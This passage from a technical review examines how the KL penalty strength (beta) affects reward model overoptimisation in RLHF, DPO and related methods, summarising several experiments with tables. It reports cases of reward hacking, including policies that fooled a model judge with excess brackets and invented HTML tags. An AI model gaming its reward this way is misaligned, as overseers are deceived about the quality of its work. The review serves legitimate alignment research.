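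Huang and colleagues' proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and that the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. It therefore covers errors from too little data, but not errors from labellers who consistently prefer the wrong thing. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem covers both, as long as the correlation holds. Huang and colleagues' limit also contains a factor of e^(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

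*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, any fixed limit on a divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward. This rules out the unbounded proxy reward in Kwa and colleagues' construction, but it doesn't guarantee any true reward.

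They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on proxy rewards that they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10. They did this because Kwa and colleagues had found that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The reward from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. However, every run had a penalty weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also penalised the policy more. A KL penalty with a larger beta might have prevented some of the collapse.

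Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty in 2026, and that many other forms of regularisation have appeared in one paper and disappeared by the next. Developers have had little reason to switch, because reward models look light-tailed and the advantage Laidlaw and colleagues measured for an alternative is small.

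## What happened when experiments varied beta?

In theory, lowering beta always raises the proxy reward but raises the true reward only up to a point. Real runs often stop before they reach the best policy for their beta, so researchers have trained the same policy with several betas and compared the results.

### The same true reward at the same KL

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a 1.2-billion-parameter reward model, using a range of KL penalties. Under larger penalties, the policy's KL levelled off sooner, and the gold reward levelled off with it. But when the team plotted gold reward against KL, all the runs followed the same curve. For example, a penalised run that settled at 20 nats would have about the same gold reward as an unpenalised run passing through 20 nats.

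They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping. Beta determines where on the reward-KL frontier a run ends, but doesn't move the frontier. If the run settles beyond the peak, the true reward still falls. A developer has to measure the true reward to choose a good beta, just as they would to choose a good stopping point. The penalty is still convenient, because a run that has settled stays near the same KL, whereas someone has to stop an unpenalised run at the right moment.

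At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no measurable improvement in true (gold) reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. Suppose two runs both have a true reward of 1.0 at 20 nats, but the proxy reward is 1.5 without a penalty and 1.8 with one. The gap is 0.5 without the penalty and 0.8 with it, although the reward model is the same.

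A likely reason is that the penalty discourages changes that add KL without adding proxy reward, such as opening responses with a new stock phrase. At the same KL, more of the policy's change is then of the kind that the reward model scores highly. If any of the extra proxy reward reflected a gain in true reward, that gain was too small to measure in this experiment.

Because of the wider gap, the team set beta to zero in all their other PPO experiments. Their fitted PPO curves therefore describe training without a KL penalty, although most RLHF uses one.

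Even with beta at zero, PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which also makes the KL from the reference policy grow much more slowly. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty. They also warn that their result on the frontier could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size.

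### Conservative scoring with several reward models

If beta only sets the stopping point, a poor reward model should need a larger beta than a good one. Coste and colleagues found this when they compared single reward models with ensembles, using training data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores for an answer in three ways:

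- Mean optimisation uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

Suppose four reward models give a bad answer 1 point each and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.8. Mean optimisation favours the bad answer, because its average is 2.0. Worst-case optimisation favours the good answer, because the bad answer's lowest score is 1. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ at 0.1 also favours the good answer, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its score to 2.0 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6.

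With PPO and no KL penalty, both conservative methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a beta of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a beta of 0.2, and the final true reward was significantly lower.

With a single reward model, a beta of 0.01 gave the highest final true reward of the values the team tried, even though it was too small to prevent overoptimisation. A larger beta can make the true reward curve level off without falling, but at a lower level than a run with some overoptimisation would reach.

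The five reward models in the ensemble disagreed more as the policy exploited individual models. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the average score, but only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ at 0.1. A beta of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly further.

Conservative scoring can't remove an error that all five reward models share, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. The label errors here were random, so the experiment didn't test the method against preferences that human labellers hold consistently.

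### A larger reward model tolerates a smaller beta

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested betas from 0.01 to 0.05 with reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both reward models had been trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The team used PPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter assistant built on Llama 2, against these reward models. They then measured the policies on 11 benchmarks covering skills such as mathematics, coding, safety and following instructions.

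With the smaller reward model, average performance dropped a lot as beta shrank. It dropped less with the larger one, whose best result came at a smaller beta. The team chose a beta of 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

At those settings, the two policies averaged 62.2 and 62.8 points, so the larger reward model made little difference to the average score. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 53% with the smaller reward model and 58% with the larger. The sweep also showed that the two reward models differed in how much the policy's score falls when beta is set too low. A reward model that works well across a wide range of betas probably makes fewer errors that the policy can exploit.

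Sensitivity to beta is only a rough sign of reward model quality, because it also depends on the scale of the scores. Ivison and colleagues didn't put the scores on a common scale, although they report that their PPO runs were robust to differences in scale. Plotting performance against KL would have shown whether scale explained the differences in sensitivity.

The best beta also depended on which benchmark served as the true reward. The smallest beta gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the policy's answers with another model's, but accuracy on GSM8K fell at that beta. The reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them produced answers that GPT-4 preferred. With AlpacaEval 2 as the only true reward, the KL penalty would have seemed unnecessary.

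### Beta in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy curve to plot, but its loss still contains beta. For each comparison, it uses the margin

m = beta × (log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)))

DPO's loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. Two variants are IPO, whose loss (m − 1)² is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, and SLiC, whose loss is 1 − m until the margin reaches 1 and zero after that. The margin is beta times the difference between the two log-ratios, so a margin of 1 requires a difference of 10 at a beta of 0.1 and 100 at a beta of 0.01. A smaller beta therefore pushes the policy further from the reference.

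*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports results for all three methods at seven betas. The policies had 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters and learned to summarise Reddit posts. Their win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, served as the true reward.

Each beta led to a different KL, and the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Most runs with smaller betas did best within the first quarter of their single pass through the data, then got worse while KL kept rising. The smallest policy reached much higher KL at the same betas and started to overoptimise almost immediately. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the exact position of any peak.

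The largest policy showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. IPO's fixed target may have helped, but these runs also ended at lower KL than DPO runs with the same beta, so some of them may not have moved far enough from the reference policy for the win rate to fall.

Beta restrains the policy less in DPO than in PPO, because the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose labellers compare two answers twice, each answer wins once, and a third answer appears in no comparison. If the reference policy gives the first two answers equal probability, then at every beta the loss is at its minimum whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and the third answer 98%.

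DPO's implicit reward, beta × log(π/π₀), can't easily replace the missing proxy curve. Researchers can measure how often it ranks the answers in a comparison correctly, but for DPO and SLiC this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it appeared only because larger policies did better on both measures.

### Resetting the reference policy

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether any fixed beta could match a KL penalty with a moving reference. Their method trains the policy for 200 steps under the penalty, then makes the current policy the new reference. This reset leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the penalty starts again from zero.

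In theory, resets should have the same effect as a smaller beta. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/beta), up to a constant, so k rounds multiply it by exp(k × score/beta), as would a single round with beta divided by k. Five rounds at a beta of 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one long run at 0.06.

The team tested this on the summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues' study. They trained the policy with GRPO and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the human-written one.

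| Policy | Fixed beta | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia policy, no fixed beta matched the resets when gold reward was plotted against KL. A run with resets at a beta of 0.3 and a run with a fixed beta of 0.06 had fairly similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Two policies with similar proxy rewards can therefore have different true rewards, depending on how they were trained.

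Lowering beta on a schedule while keeping the original reference model worked better than a fixed beta but not as well as resets, which need many more training steps. The last row of the table is an exception to the general pattern, and the study doesn't explain it.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the kind of policy each round settles on. A policy is at a sharp peak if a small change in its weights would greatly reduce its proxy reward. They argue that similar answers can get very different scores at such a peak. Since the true quality of similar answers shouldn't differ that much, some of the scores must be wrong. Such errors are less likely at a flatter peak.

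In each round, the gradient (how much the reward changes with each weight) grew at first, then shrank once the proxy reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next round then started where the reward model's scores were more reliable.

Gradient regularisation directly steers training towards flat regions by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient. The team estimates the penalty's effect on the weights by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again and using the difference. In their mathematics experiments, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

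The proof behind the method assumes actions that vary continuously, like the movements of a robot, but a language model chooses separate words. The proof also covers only sharp errors. A reward model that adds a little to the score for every extra sentence could lead the policy to a flat peak of very long answers, and gradient regularisation might even favour that peak.

### When a penalty beat early stopping

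The same team trained Qwen2.5 policies of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with and without a penalty. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the comparisons for the reward models and later judged the policies against reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
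| Reference resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The team used the win rate during training to decide when to stop, so the unpenalised policies didn't get low scores just because they had trained for too long. The KL penalty still improved the win rate at every size, by 4 to 9 points. If the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, as it was in Gao and colleagues' experiment, it should not have improved the win rate.

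The size of the improvement is uncertain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the whole process twice, including the training of the initial policy and the reward model. The three win rates with the KL penalty were 25.1%, 27.6% (the figure in the table) and 38.5%. The 21.7% win rate without the penalty has no published repeats. The team also chose the best of several betas for the penalised runs, which gave those runs more chances of a good result.

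### Model judges and checkable answers

On GSM8K, the effect of the KL penalty depended on where the reward came from. In one set of runs, a program checked the final answer. In another, a Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct judge was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Both rewards included extra points for formatting. The table shows the share of test problems the policy solved.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
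|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, beta = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the judge ended at 1.9% accuracy, far below the untrained model. Policies in these experiments learned to fool the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With the penalty, accuracy reached 55.5%, though the team reports no repeats for this size. For the smaller policy, the penalty's advantage was 3.5 points over three seeds, which could easily be noise.

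When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty made almost no difference to the larger policy and reduced the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points. The team used a beta of 0.05 without tuning it, so a smaller beta might have reduced accuracy less.

Policies can still exploit part of a rule-based reward. In one experiment, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3. Without regularisation, the smaller policy concentrated too much on formatting. Gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

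This difference between learned and checkable rewards helps explain current practice. Lambert describes the KL penalty as standard in RLHF, but Ackermann and colleagues say recent work on tasks with verifiable answers has generally dropped it. They cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, still used a KL penalty to train Kimi K2, according to the model's 2025 report. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to a concern for stability. These are only three open models, and their successors may have changed methods again.

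Dropping the KL penalty makes sense when the reward is an accurate check, because the policy then has fewer errors to exploit. But the same model may also train on tasks such as writing or giving advice, where a reward model or another language model supplies the score. The collapse to 1.9% shows why a setting that works for checkable mathematics may be dangerous for those tasks.

### Delaying the fall, raising the peak and moving the frontier

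Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether the KL penalty works, partly because they measure different effects. A penalty might delay or prevent the fall in true reward, raise the peak true reward, or raise the true reward at a given KL.

The best-supported finding is that a large enough beta delays or prevents the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues' penalised runs settled at a lower KL, and Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation with a beta of 0.2. Ivison and colleagues' smaller reward model gave much better results at larger betas, and the KL penalty prevented the collapse on GSM8K. In all these cases, the penalty may have helped only by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

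Testing whether beta raises the peak requires comparing the best checkpoint of each run, so the final accuracies on GSM8K aren't enough. Stopping the unpenalised run before its first step would have given 37.5%, so a well-timed stop would have reduced the penalty's advantage from 54 points to 18 or less. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, which used early stopping, the peak was higher with a penalty, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit.

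Testing whether beta moves the frontier also requires measuring KL. Gao and colleagues found that beta didn't move it. The DPO results are broadly consistent with this, since a formula based on KL alone described the win rates fairly well across betas. The summarisation experiment with resets moved the frontier by changing the reference policy, and no fixed beta did the same.

The two experiments' results for the peak still conflict. If the frontier doesn't move, an unpenalised run should pass through the same peak as a penalised one. The experiments differed in many ways, but the most important difference may be how they trained without a penalty. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which restrains each update even when beta is zero. Ackermann and colleagues used a form of GRPO with one update per batch of answers, which has no such restraint. Without any restraint, a policy might move past the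 best region quickly or miss it altogether, and then early stopping can't recover what a penalty would have preserved. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but repeating both experiments with and without PPO's restraint would do so.

### Comparing reward models at more than one beta

A plot at a single beta can make a poor reward model look safe. For example, suppose the true reward curves of two reward models follow Gao and colleagues' PPO formula. Both have a gain coefficient a of 1, but the loss coefficient b is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

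| KL where the run settles (nats) | True reward, b = 0.4 | True reward, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 25 | 1.78 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |

If beta is large enough to hold both policies at 4 nats, the first reward model yields 91% as much true reward as the second, a difference that a noisy measurement might not detect. At 100 nats, it yields about a quarter as much. The large beta hides the difference by keeping both policies from reaching the answers on which the first reward model fails.

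Beta's effect depends on the scale of the scores, so using the same beta for both reward models doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose the first reward model's scores are all doubled, which leaves its ranking of answers unchanged. If the scores are normally distributed and training finds the best policy for each beta, the KL quadruples. A beta that led to 12.5 nats now leads to 50, and the true reward drops from 1.75 to 1.54. The rescaled reward model looks worse only because the policy has optimised harder against it.

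A fairer test is to train a policy at several betas for each reward model and compare true rewards at the same KL. At least one beta should be small enough for the true reward to fall, so the plot shows where each peak lies. The training method should also stay the same, since best-of-n, PPO and GRPO use KL differently.

Comparing the gaps between the curves requires more care than comparing true rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gap at a given KL was wider with a penalty, although the reward model hadn't changed. So two teams with equally good reward models can get different gaps at the same KL if only one of them trains with a penalty. The gaps for two reward models are easiest to interpret when the policies were trained under the same kind of penalty and both rewards are on a common scale.

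Such a sweep takes a lot of compute. Each of Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs with the smaller reward model took three days on a 256-core cluster of TPUs (Google's machine-learning processors). At that rate, testing four betas with one reward model would take twelve days, or more than a month with three seeds per beta.
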